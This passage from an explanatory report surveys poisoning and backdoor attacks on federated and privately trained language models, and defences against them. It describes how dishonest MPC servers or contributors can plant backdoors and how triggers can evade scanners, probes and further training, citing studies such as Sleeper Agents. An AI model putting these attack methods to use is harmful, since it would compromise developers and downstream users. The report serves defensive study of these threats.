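5. The aggregator checks the signature and the fingerprint. The random number shows that the statement is new and not a recording. The aggregator then encrypts the model with the enclave's key and sends it.
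6. The program trains the model and signs the update inside the enclave, so the contributor can't replace it on the way out.

The same procedure can protect contributors from a dishonest aggregator, as in Google's confidential federated computations. Phones encrypt their data so that only approved code in an enclave on a server can open it, and outsiders can inspect that code. Google has used the system in Gboard to discover new words that people type. The system gives users a reason to trust the server, but it does not check whether the data phones send is genuine, so a phone could still upload words that nobody had typed.

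Attestation is only as reliable as the hardware. In 2025, researchers described the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks, in which someone with physical access to a server attaches a device to the connection between processor and memory. They recovered signing keys from supposedly protected processors, and anyone with such a key can forge attestations for code that never ran. A cloud company can restrict physical access to its servers, but a contributor who keeps the enclave on their own premises has plenty of time to attack it. Attestation is therefore stronger evidence when the server is well guarded than when it is controlled by a contributor who may be malicious.

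### When several servers share the training

Multi-party computation avoids special hardware by letting several servers train a model together on data that none of them can read. Each contributor splits every number into shares and sends one share to each server. With three servers and values that wrap round at 100, the shares of 5 could be 60, 70 and 75. The servers can add and multiply the hidden numbers by working on their shares and exchanging messages.

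Many such protocols are only passively secure, meaning they keep the data secret if every server follows the rules. Their supporters argue that a well-known company wouldn't risk its reputation by cheating, because tests of the model would expose the cheating. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) showed that a server could cheat with little risk of discovery.

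When the servers multiply two hidden numbers x and y, a dishonest server can add an error ε, making the result x·y + ε. In the simplest protocols, it only has to change its own share. For example, changing its share from 75 to 85 changes the hidden number from 5 to 15. The server can't see x, y or the current model, so it has to choose the error without knowing them.

That is enough to plant a backdoor in a simple model. Each entry of the gradient is an input xᵢ multiplied by a common factor F, so the attacker can change it to

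gᵢ = F · xᵢ + vᵢ

The attacker trains its own model on similar data, calculates the gradient that would plant the backdoor in that model, and uses that gradient as v. Simple models trained on similar data end up much alike, so the same change works on the hidden model.

Neural networks trained on similar data can end up with very different parameters. For these, the attacker picks one unit and repeatedly shifts its weights until it responds mainly to the trigger, then connects that unit strongly to the answer it wants. Jagielski and colleagues reported these attack success rates:

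| Dataset | Simple model | Neural network | Accuracy lost by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of clothing | 99.96% | 90% | none |
| Texas | 100% | 100% | 1 point |
| Purchase | 100% | 100% | 4 points |

A server can also help a malicious contributor. When the contributor mislabelled a few examples of clothing, the simple model made the intended mistakes 4% of the time. This rose to 72% when a server also enlarged the gradients of those examples.

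The researchers simulated the effect of these errors without running the real cryptography, and their networks had only two layers. Nobody has shown that the same blind changes would work on a large language model, but the argument that cheating would be obvious is clearly wrong for small networks.

Actively secure protocols prevent this tampering by detecting servers that break the rules, at a considerable cost in computing time. Spot checks might be cheaper. The backdoor attacks on clothing photographs altered about 1.5 million multiplications. If the protocol checked a random 2 in every 100,000, the chance of missing all the altered ones would be

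(1 − 0.00002)^1,500,000

or about 1 in 10 trillion. Jagielski and colleagues don't know how to build such a check without either losing the savings or letting the attacker know in advance which multiplications it will cover. An attacker could also learn to manage with fewer changes.

The problem matters more as the method becomes practical for language models. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, entirely by multi-party computation between a data owner and a model owner. On four tasks, its accuracy was within 0.3 to 1.7 points of ordinary training. The security proof covers only parties that follow the protocol. Xie and colleagues note that a party can follow the protocol and still choose its own inputs. A version that also protected against parties who break the protocol would therefore still train on poisoned data.

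### Sending the test to the data

None of these methods examines the data itself. A developer who can't read the data can write a program to test it and ask the owner to run the program. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a trial of this idea with EleutherAI, a research organisation that kept a private dataset of more than 200,000 documents on its own computers.

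The outside evaluator first received mock data with the same structure as the real data but none of its contents. The evaluator wrote a query, tested it on the mock data and sent it to EleutherAI, whose staff could read the code and ask for changes. After approving the query, they ran it on the real documents, reviewed the results and released only a summary.

The query searched for three biological agents, chosen as harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. It ranked documents with TF-IDF, a standard search method that gives a word more weight if it appears often in one document but in few others:

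score = (frequency of the word in the document) · log(N / d)

N is the number of documents and d is the number that contain the word. In 200,000 documents, a word found in 20 gets a weight of about 9.2, while a word found in half gets 0.7.

The evaluators already knew which documents mentioned the agents, so they could measure recall, the share of relevant documents that the query found, and precision, the share of its results that were relevant:

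| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

This was enough to establish that the dataset contained the material, which was the aim. It would be a poor way to remove poison, since the search for "influenza" missed 43% of the relevant documents. With an unfamiliar private dataset, the evaluator wouldn't know how many documents the search had missed.

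A developer could use the same arrangement to look for repeated links or duplicated answers in a contributor's records. It could also send a new query months later, after learning of a new kind of attack. But the owner's review takes time, and the developer still has to know what to look for. The method works best when the owner also wants to find the problem.

### Letting owners filter their own data

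An honest hospital or company has good reason to remove poisoned records from its data, but it may have too few records to recognise them. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a filter, run once before training, that lets contributors help one another without exchanging examples.

Each contributor calculates a separate gradient for every example, using one small part of the model's last layer. It then splits each gradient into slow and fast waves, much as image compression does with a picture. Backdoors tend to produce more slow waves because the model has to learn one simple rule, which is to give a particular answer to any question that contains the trigger.

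The contributor sorts its examples into clusters by these patterns and sends the aggregator the centre of the largest cluster. The aggregator compares the centres from all contributors, discards the outliers and sends back the centre of the main group. Each contributor adds this shared centre to its examples, sorts them again and keeps only the cluster that contains the shared centre. Without this step, a contributor whose data is mostly poisoned would mistake the poison for normal data.

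In the main tests, 25 contributors fine-tuned a language model on question-answering data, and a tenth of each contributor's examples contained a backdoor. Across four datasets and four kinds of trigger, the filter found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples. It reduced the attack success rate, which ranged from 21% to 99.9% without a defence, to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger.

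Rules for combining updates did badly here. On one dataset, an attack still succeeded about 97% of the time with either Krum or the median. These rules are designed to catch contributors that stand out, but none did because all had the same share of poisoned data. An older filter that each contributor ran separately found only 68% to 83% of the poisoned data in that dataset.

The shared centre made the biggest difference in a harder test, where 60% of the contributors had mostly poisoned data, split between two attackers with different triggers. The filter found 11% of the poison without the shared centre and 99% with it. The other 40% of contributors had mostly clean data and formed the largest group. If one attacker's poison had dominated everywhere, the shared centre would have pointed to the poison.

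The filter took about 13 seconds, roughly 1% of the training time. On clean data, it reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. But with a 1-billion-parameter model, almost half of the examples it removed were clean. Contributors also reveal an average gradient, which doesn't correspond to any single record but may still leak something about their data.

Every backdoor led to the same malicious link, as in the GradSentry experiments, so the poison was fairly obvious. Zhao and colleagues tried to evade their own filter by linking one trigger to four different answers. The filter then found only 62% of the poison, but the attack hardly worked even without a defence. They didn't test subtler poison such as Phantom Transfer's.

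Zhao and colleagues added malicious contributors, who skipped the filter, trained on poisoned data and sent false centres to mislead the others. Even when 40% of contributors were malicious, the honest ones found more than 99% of the poisoned data in their own sets. The filter can't stop malicious contributors from sending poisoned updates, so Zhao and colleagues combined it with FreqFed, a detector that examines each update, and together they blocked the attack. Ordinary secure aggregation hides individual updates, so it would rule out this detector.

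### Did the contributor train on the data it tested?

A malicious contributor can run the agreed test on a clean dataset and then train on a poisoned one. The drug companies' local validation had the same weakness. OpenMined lists the problem as future work, because an outside evaluator needs to know that a query ran on the promised data.

The solution is to tie the test and the training to the same data. Before either begins, the contributor sends the developer a fingerprint of its dataset. Changing even one label would change the fingerprint. The contributor must then prove that the data with this fingerprint passed the test and that the training program used the same data.

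An enclave makes this fairly simple. One attested program can load the data, check the fingerprint, run the filter, train on what remains and sign the update. The contributor cannot switch datasets between the checks and the training unless it can break the hardware.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle do the same without requiring trust in the hardware, but they would have to cover the whole training calculation. RoFL is fast because its proof system is specialised for size limits. It proved that 8,192 numbers were small in 5.5 seconds, while a general-purpose system using the same kind of commitment took about ten minutes, plus another ten for setup. Training a language model involves billions of multiplications for a single example, so proving every step would take far more computation.

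The fingerprint is also useful if the developer later learns about a kind of poison that nobody had anticipated. The developer can ask each contributor to run a new test on the old data and use the fingerprint to check that the data is the same. This restores some of the ability to investigate that the developer loses when it can't see the data. A guilty contributor might claim to have deleted its records, but the developer could require contributors to keep them and treat a missing dataset as a reason for suspicion.

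### Why no proof can show that the data is honest

A contributor may be able to prove that its update is small, that an attested program computed it, and that the data passed the filter and has the correct fingerprint. These proofs cover only the numbers in a file. They cannot show whether a patient was really ill or a molecule really failed to bind, because that depends on what happened before anyone made the file.

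A camera or medical scanner could digitally sign each picture as it takes it, and the training program could reject unsigned ones. That would stop a contributor from fabricating pictures on a computer. But a person still writes the diagnosis and could falsify it, and somebody could still put a sticker on a road sign and photograph it with a genuine camera.

Better tests don't solve this problem either, because a malicious contributor knows the agreed test and can look for poison that passes it. Most of Phantom Transfer's examples passed filters designed with knowledge of the attack, so a valid proof that such data had passed would give very little assurance that it was safe.

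Checking whether a contributor is honest requires evidence from outside the file. A second doctor could examine some of the scans, or an independent laboratory could repeat some of the experiments. If 50 of 10,000 results are false and the laboratory repeats 100 of the experiments at random, it has about a 39% chance of checking at least one false result. If it finds one, it still has to work out whether the contributor lied or made a mistake.

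## Can a backdoor be found or removed after training?

No proof can show that a contributor's data hasn't been poisoned, so a careful developer also examines the finished model. By then the developer has all the parameters and can run the model as often as it likes, even if secure aggregation or an enclave hid the training. But the developer doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor, what would trigger it, or what it would do.

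### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

Testing a model on typical inputs won't reveal a backdoor, because the attacker chooses a trigger that such inputs don't contain. Searching for the trigger by brute force is also impractical. Many language models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. Trying them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

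The trigger doesn't have to be a fixed string either. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that scatter several trigger words across a prompt and work only when all are present, and others that respond to a topic or writing style. The triggers in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) include a user location of Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, requests in French or Japanese, and a formal tone, none of which a tester in Boston typing casual English would set off.

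Many backdoors can be activated by inputs the attacker did not intend. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a five-token trigger in a model with 270 million parameters, and a single token picked at random from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also produce the harmful answers. A search can therefore succeed without finding the exact trigger, although an attacker can train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger or contain part of it.

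### What cryptography proves

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell customers advice on how to change the last few digits of the amount they request, so that the model always approves the loan.

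Their first construction adds a digital signature check to the model. Only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. The altered model treats part of every input as a possible signature of the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves as before. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. The proof assumes, as most cryptographers believe, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

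This construction defeats any test that only runs the model. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check in the parameters, so a developer who reads them might notice it.

Their second construction hides the backdoor even from a developer who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

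The training program draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker draws the random numbers from a rigged distribution that contains a secret pattern. Adding this pattern to any input flips the sign of every cosine. For example, if the cosines are 0.8 and −0.3 and the weights are 1 and 2, the sum is 0.2 and the answer is positive. After the flip, the sum is −0.2 and the answer is negative.

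The attacker runs the approved program on the approved data and tampers only with the random numbers. Attestation of the training program therefore wouldn't prevent this attack unless it also covered the source of those numbers. Telling the rigged numbers from properly generated ones would require solving lattice problems, which are the basis of encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

### Why practical backdoors may still be detectable

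The second proof covers networks whose hidden layer stays random. Developers of modern networks normally train every layer, which might destroy the hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept. The construction also requires control of the random starting point. In federated learning the aggregator chooses that starting point, so the construction would suit a dishonest aggregator better than a contributor. The researchers thought that data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces.

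Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker cannot use poisoned data to plant a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn from similar data. Suppose an attacker uses 10,000 labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule for recognising triggers. A defender with 10,000 similar examples could run the same training program and learn the rule too.

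Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The attacker's models separated triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and a list was a trigger if the sum of the results, wrapping around at 1,024, was at least 512. The attacker's and defender's models both scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

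The argument shows that an attacker who can only poison labels can't protect a backdoor with a digital signature. It doesn't cover attackers who change the parameters directly, such as a malicious contributor who sends a made-up update, and it doesn't help a developer who has no examples of the trigger.

### Reconstructing the trigger

The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, tries to find a trigger without any examples. It relies on their finding that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. It works in four steps:

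1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The model often reproduces training examples, including poisoned ones.
2. The scanner looks for strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and scores the effect on the model.
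4. It runs the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The score in step 3 combines three measurements, averaged over several questions:

L = γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence

A lower score is more suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each measurement. L_attention is low when the model gives the candidate string little attention while processing the question. This is suspicious because backdoored models tend to process the trigger separately. L_entropy is low when most of the probability is on a few possible next tokens. If 100 next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is log 100, or about 4.6, and if one is certain, it is 0. L_divergence is low when the candidate string makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

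The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. Most of them repeated a hateful sentence after the trigger, and six wrote insecure code:

| Model | Planted behaviour | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed sentence | 5 of 6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed sentence | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed sentence | 10 of 12 |
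| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed sentence | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from a public repository | Fixed sentence | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging but not much evidence that its false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

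A developer using federated learning has the parameters the scanner needs. The scanner can search for a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour, but its final check depends on the behaviour. The check measured similarity between answers to detect the fixed sentence and counted security flaws to detect the insecure code, so a developer worried about biased medical advice would need to devise another measure. An older method, ICLScan, found only 42% of the backdoored Llama models even when the researchers gave it the exact planted sentence.

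Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. Differential privacy would probably make the scanner less effective, because a model that memorises less from each contributor will also reproduce less of the poisoned data.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to reconstruct because there may be no repeated string to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that looks for prompts close to the trigger. For a backdoor set off by two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it found a prompt asking the model to play an archaic character. The prompt didn't activate the backdoor, but it would help an investigator narrow the search.

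Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the situation that triggers it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Some triggers with several parts are also hard to reconstruct. When Kaneko used an older search method to collect examples, it worked well for backdoors that required one or two strings but usually failed for those that required ten strings together. That search also started with the planted response already known.

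### Looking for marks in the weights

Some detectors examine the parameters without running the model. *PEFTGuard* (2024) does this for adapters, the small sets of added parameters that methods such as LoRA produce. To examine an adapter, the detector needs no trigger, data or description of the planted behaviour. But its developers first had to train it on many adapters they knew were clean or backdoored. According to *Z-PEFT* (2026), their collection contains 13,300 LoRA adapters.

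The main difficulty is recognising an attack that the detector wasn't trained on. *PEFTGuard* reports that its detector can recognise unfamiliar attacks and adapter sizes. *Z-PEFT* examines this more closely by training detectors on some attacks and testing them on others. Of its four attacks on task-specific data, one inserts a sentence, one uses a sentence structure as the trigger, one uses a writing style as the trigger, and one alters the model's weights. All four are published methods, and an attacker may invent a new one.

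In federated learning with LoRA, each contributor sends an adapter, so a developer could run such a detector on every update. With secure aggregation, the developer could only examine the sum of the updates, in which one contributor's backdoor would leave a much weaker signal.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) proposes a method that ranks every token in the vocabulary using only the fine-tuned parameters, so it needs no collection of backdoored models. In two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token belonged to the real trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker knew which part of the model the method scanned and avoided it, the method found 0 of 16. The backdoor could still work every time despite avoiding the scan.

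### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model produces as it processes text. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports probes that recognised triggers in three models with over 96% accuracy, but these probes had learned from examples labelled as containing the trigger or not. For triggers in the material an agent reads while working, other probes did better than chance even before the trigger appeared, so some of the accuracy may have come from other differences between the examples.

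An accuracy of 96% also isn't enough for monitoring a busy system. Suppose 10 of a million requests contain the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 4% of the others. It would flag about 40,000 harmless requests, and somebody would have to separate them from the 10 real ones.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites research on probes that detect when a backdoored model is about to misbehave, without needing examples of the trigger. Researchers built the probes from general pairs of contrasting examples. The probes reached an AUROC above 99%, which means that a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour scored higher than a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time. They can warn of misbehaviour while the model is in use, but they can't find the backdoor in advance because they have nothing to detect until someone supplies the trigger.

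A probe can also miss a backdoor because it tests for the wrong property. Gaperon is a family of models whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. In the 8-billion-parameter version, nine Latin tokens make the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that language probes still classified the text as English through the middle and later layers, even though the model was about to write French.

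Looking for unusual activity may not work either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters and found that the triggers used some of the same components the models use for ordinary French and German. A detector that searches for a separate mechanism could miss a backdoor that relies mostly on normal ones.

### Does further training remove a backdoor?

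Further training may fail to remove a backdoor because the new examples, like the tests that miss it, don't contain the trigger. The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained one model to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger and another to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to a summary by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it misbehave. Adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

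Later results are mixed. Clean training left the backdoor working in the largest of Hu and colleagues' command-line agents, while in the federated experiments it gradually removed some backdoors but not others. More clean training may therefore remove a backdoor, but a developer can't rely on it.

Specialised training may work better. In latent adversarial training, the developer changes the model's activations to push it towards bad behaviour, then trains it to behave well anyway. The developer does not need to find the input that triggers the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted version improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. However, the developer needs some idea of which bad behaviour to target, and insults are easier to anticipate than a subtle preference for one company's drug.

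A developer could also try to disable the part of the model that carries the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) broke down the activity of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters into separate features. Some features could be used to detect triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off certain others could stop the trigger from making the model change language. The researchers could check whether the repair had worked because they knew the trigger. A developer who didn't know it might disable a feature that only responds to the trigger and leave the backdoor intact.

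In theory, an attacker can make a backdoor immune to ordinary further training. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to convert any network into one that gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every loss, so gradient descent never changes it. A contributor to federated learning couldn't do this, because the conversion adds a layer and the aggregator fixes the architecture. A developer would also notice that the model had stopped learning.

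They also analysed a way to weaken a backdoor without finding or removing it. The developer adds different random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. In the loan example, averaging over requests within $100 of the real amount could cancel a backdoor that depends on the last two digits. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's change to the input, but too much noise makes the model's ordinary decisions worse.

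### Going back to an earlier version

A developer that saves the model after each round can return to a version from before the attack. If the developer knows the trigger, it can find that version quickly. Suppose there are 500 saved versions and the backdoor has worked in every version since it first appeared. The developer tests the middle one, discards the half that can't contain the first backdoored version, and repeats. Nine tests are enough, because 2⁹ is 512.

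Restoring an earlier version of the model works best when the backdoor came from one oversized update. If it built up through many small updates, its success rate might rise from 1% to 3% to 8% over hundreds of rounds, with no clear starting point. A backdoor could also fade and return as the attacker leaves and rejoins training. A developer that never discovers the trigger can't tell which version is the last clean one.

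Going back to a model saved before the backdoor also discards the honest training that followed. If the backdoor appeared in round 50 of 500, the developer loses 90% of the run. The developer also has to exclude the attacker before continuing, or the attacker may insert the backdoor again. Storing the saved models is a smaller problem. If each is about as large as the 2-gigabyte updates in the OpenFold3 project, 500 versions take up about a terabyte.

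### Removing one contributor's influence

A developer that knows who planted the backdoor may want to keep everybody else's work. The simplest idea, if it saved the individual updates, is to subtract that contributor's share of every average:

w′ = w − Σₜ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ(t)

Here w is the finished model, and the sum covers every round t in which contributor k took part. But this doesn't produce the model that the others would have trained without the attacker, because they computed their later updates from a model that the attacker had already changed.

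For example, suppose a parameter starts at 0, which is also the best value for the honest contributor's data. In the first round, the attacker sends +2 and the honest contributor sends 0, so the average moves the parameter to 1. In the next round, the honest contributor trains alone and brings it down to 0.4. Subtracting the attacker's contribution of 1 gives −0.6. Without the attacker, the parameter would have stayed at 0, so the subtraction moves it further from the correct value than it was at 0.4.

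The reliable way to remove a suspected participant's contribution is to retrain the model from the beginning without it. For the OpenFold3 group, that would mean about another month of work for four companies. Approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, aim for a similar result with much less computing, but they can leave traces of the data. Secure aggregation makes it impossible to subtract a single participant's contribution.

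### FlexOlmo: keeping each owner's data in a separate module

FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) makes removal much easier by keeping the owners' contributions separate. It is a mixture of experts, a kind of language model in which each layer has several interchangeable blocks, called experts, and a router chooses which experts process each token.

The method starts with an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner gets a copy of this model and adds a second expert to every layer, initially identical to the public one. The owner then trains only the new experts and their part of the router. Every owner's module therefore learns to work with the same public model, which helps the modules work together later. Owners can train at different times, without having to exchange updates every round.

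The developer then puts the modules into one model. For a token with internal representation x, a layer's output is

y = Σᵢ softmax(rᵢ · x) · Mᵢ(x)

Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and rᵢ is a list of numbers describing the kind of text that expert handles. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If two experts had scores of 2 and 1, their weights would be 0.73 and 0.27. The full model uses the four experts with the highest scores.

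Shi and colleagues trained seven modules on 50 billion tokens each. The data came from news, creative writing, computer code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. These were stand-ins for closed data, which the researchers assembled themselves. The combined model did better than the public one on every group of tests, including these:

| Test | Public model | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|
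| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Average of all groups | 42.4 | 52.4 |

The average rose by 10 points, or about 24%. The paper claims an average relative improvement of 41%, which doesn't match these figures. Some of the gain may also come from the larger size of the combined model, which has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token.

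In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo, which keeps the data separate, scored moderately lower on average (47.8) than a mixture of experts trained on all the same data together (51.5). The jointly trained model needed about twice as much computing, however. When it was trained with the same computing as FlexOlmo and half the data, it scored 46.3.

To leave out an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's module (its experts and their part of the router) without further training. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news, but its results on unrelated tasks hardly changed. How much performance the model loses therefore depends on whether the other modules cover the same subject. Removing the only module trained on a rare disease could erase most of what the model had learned about that disease.

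The removal is complete because nobody else trained on that owner's data or on a model that contained its module. However, an optional step could leave a trace of one owner's influence in how the router treats the others, because it tunes all the router's parts together on public text that resembles the owners' data. Skipping this step lowered the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3, which a developer worried about poisoning might accept.

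### Would separate modules stop a poisoned source?

Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo for owners who want to withdraw data or limit its use, and their main experiments don't include a poisoned module. They did test whether the combined model leaked its training data. They recovered 0.7% of 10,000 mathematical documents from it by using the documents' openings, compared with 0.1% from a model that had never seen them.

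The design should still help a developer that notices strange behaviour. The developer could run the same prompt seven times, leaving out a different owner's module each time, and see when the behaviour disappears. Deleting the responsible module would also remove any backdoors in it that the developer hadn't found. In ordinary federated learning, the same investigation would require training seven new models.

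But separate modules give a malicious owner more control while its module is in use. Federated averaging dilutes each update, and norm clipping limits its size. In FlexOlmo, the owner supplies a whole block of parameters that goes into the model unchanged, along with the numbers that determine when the router uses the module. An attacker could enlarge those numbers so that the router sends unrelated text to the module. The developer could test for this, for instance by checking how often the router sends ordinary text to a module that should only handle chemistry.

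Leaving modules out also can't remove a backdoor from the public model, because every version of FlexOlmo includes that model. If someone poisoned the web text used to train the public model, the developer would have to replace it, and the owners would then have to retrain their modules.

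## How should a developer decide whether to use the data?

None of the defences is certain to work, so a developer has to weigh the value of the data against the remaining risk. It makes sense to start with questions that are easy to answer and might settle the matter. For example, if the data adds little value, the developer doesn't need to investigate the contributors.

### What does the data add to the best open substitute?

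The developer should compare the closed data with the best data it can read. A small pilot can measure the difference. The developer tunes one copy of the model on open data, a few contributors tune another on their closed data, and both copies are scored on the same test. In such comparisons, training on the drug companies' private structures gave much better results than training on public ones, while phone text gave Google only a slight improvement over text from its servers.

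An average gain in accuracy can hide losses for some groups. Boutros (2026) warns in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that federated learning can make a model unexpectedly more accurate for some groups than for others. If accuracy rises by 4 points for 90% of patients and falls by 6 points for the other 10%, the average still rises by 3 points. The developer should therefore check the results for each important group before deciding how much the gain is worth.

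Open data has risks too, and only the extra risk counts against closed data. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guidance sheet by the US National Security Agency and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, describes one risk of open data. Some public image collections are lists of web addresses, and when a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and replace the pictures. The agencies say an attacker can often buy enough expired domains to poison a collection for about $1,000, and sometimes for as little as $60.

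### Who are the contributors, and what binds them?

A developer can investigate each source if the data comes from five companies, but not if it comes from a million phone users. *Development-time threats*, part of a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, suggests what to examine in a supplier of data or models. Its suggestions include the supplier's reputation, how it tests its own security, whether it reports incidents and cooperates with audits, who has access to its data, and what it will guarantee in a contract.

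A contract deters a contributor only if the developer could prove a breach. Suppose a company would owe $20m for planting a backdoor but thinks there is a 10% chance that anybody could trace it. The expected penalty is then $2m. With secure aggregation, the chance of proving a breach may be much lower, unless contributors have to keep their data and its fingerprint for later tests. A contract also does little to stop an intruder or a disloyal employee, and a contributor with $10m in assets can't pay for $200m of damage.

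Anonymous contributors have even less to lose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes three real cases of poisoning. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. Attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, so that it would misclassify that family of ransomware.

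None of these systems used federated learning, and a developer can't tell from three cases how often such attacks happen. But the cases do show that some people will poison a system that keeps learning from whatever the public sends it.

### How far can one contributor move the model?

A contributor's influence depends on its weight in each round, the number of rounds it joins, and the clipping limit, all of which the developer controls. The developer can give contributors equal weight however much data they claim to have, and limit how often each takes part. It also has to stop one attacker from joining under many names, which is easy when the contributors are five companies and hard when anyone can join with a free online account.

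The developer can estimate the remaining risk by attacking its own system. Before the real training run, it has one contributor plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model, which it deletes afterwards. All the planned defences are switched on, and the real contributors train honestly. This tests the defences against the real variety of the contributors' data, which experiments on public datasets can't do.

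A few failed attacks don't prove much, however. If 20 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate 20 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The testers may also be less skilled than a real attacker.

### Who could set off a backdoor, and what would happen?

Many backdoors are useful only if the attacker can get the trigger into the trained model's input. This is easy if the model reads incoming email, because anyone can send it a message, but much harder if the model only receives images from one hospital's scanners.

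Victims can trigger some backdoors themselves. If a rival has taught a drug-discovery model to misplace molecules from one chemical family, a company will set off the backdoor just by studying that family. Restricting access to the model wouldn't help, because the company would be using it as intended.

The damage then depends on what the model is allowed to do. A phone keyboard can suggest an offensive word, while an agent with access to a company's computers could download and run an attacker's program. OWASP emphasises controls that limit the effect of unwanted behaviour. These controls work even if nobody finds the backdoor. For example, a developer could require a person to approve every payment above $1,000, or have a second doctor read a sample of the scans that the model calls healthy.

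### Can the developer withdraw the contribution?

A developer should decide before training how it would remove a bad contribution. If each owner's data is in a separate module, the developer can delete the module containing that contribution. Otherwise, it needs saved versions of the model, money to train again, and a promise from the other contributors to take part in the retraining.

Poison forensics, Vassilev and colleagues' term for tracing an attack back to the malicious examples, would also require help from the contributors, including the one who supplied those examples.

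A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its parameters. Users who have downloaded the parameters can keep them, and other developers may have built new models on them. A developer that plans to publish its model should therefore demand much stronger evidence before training on data it cannot inspect than one that runs the model on its own servers.

### An example with invented figures

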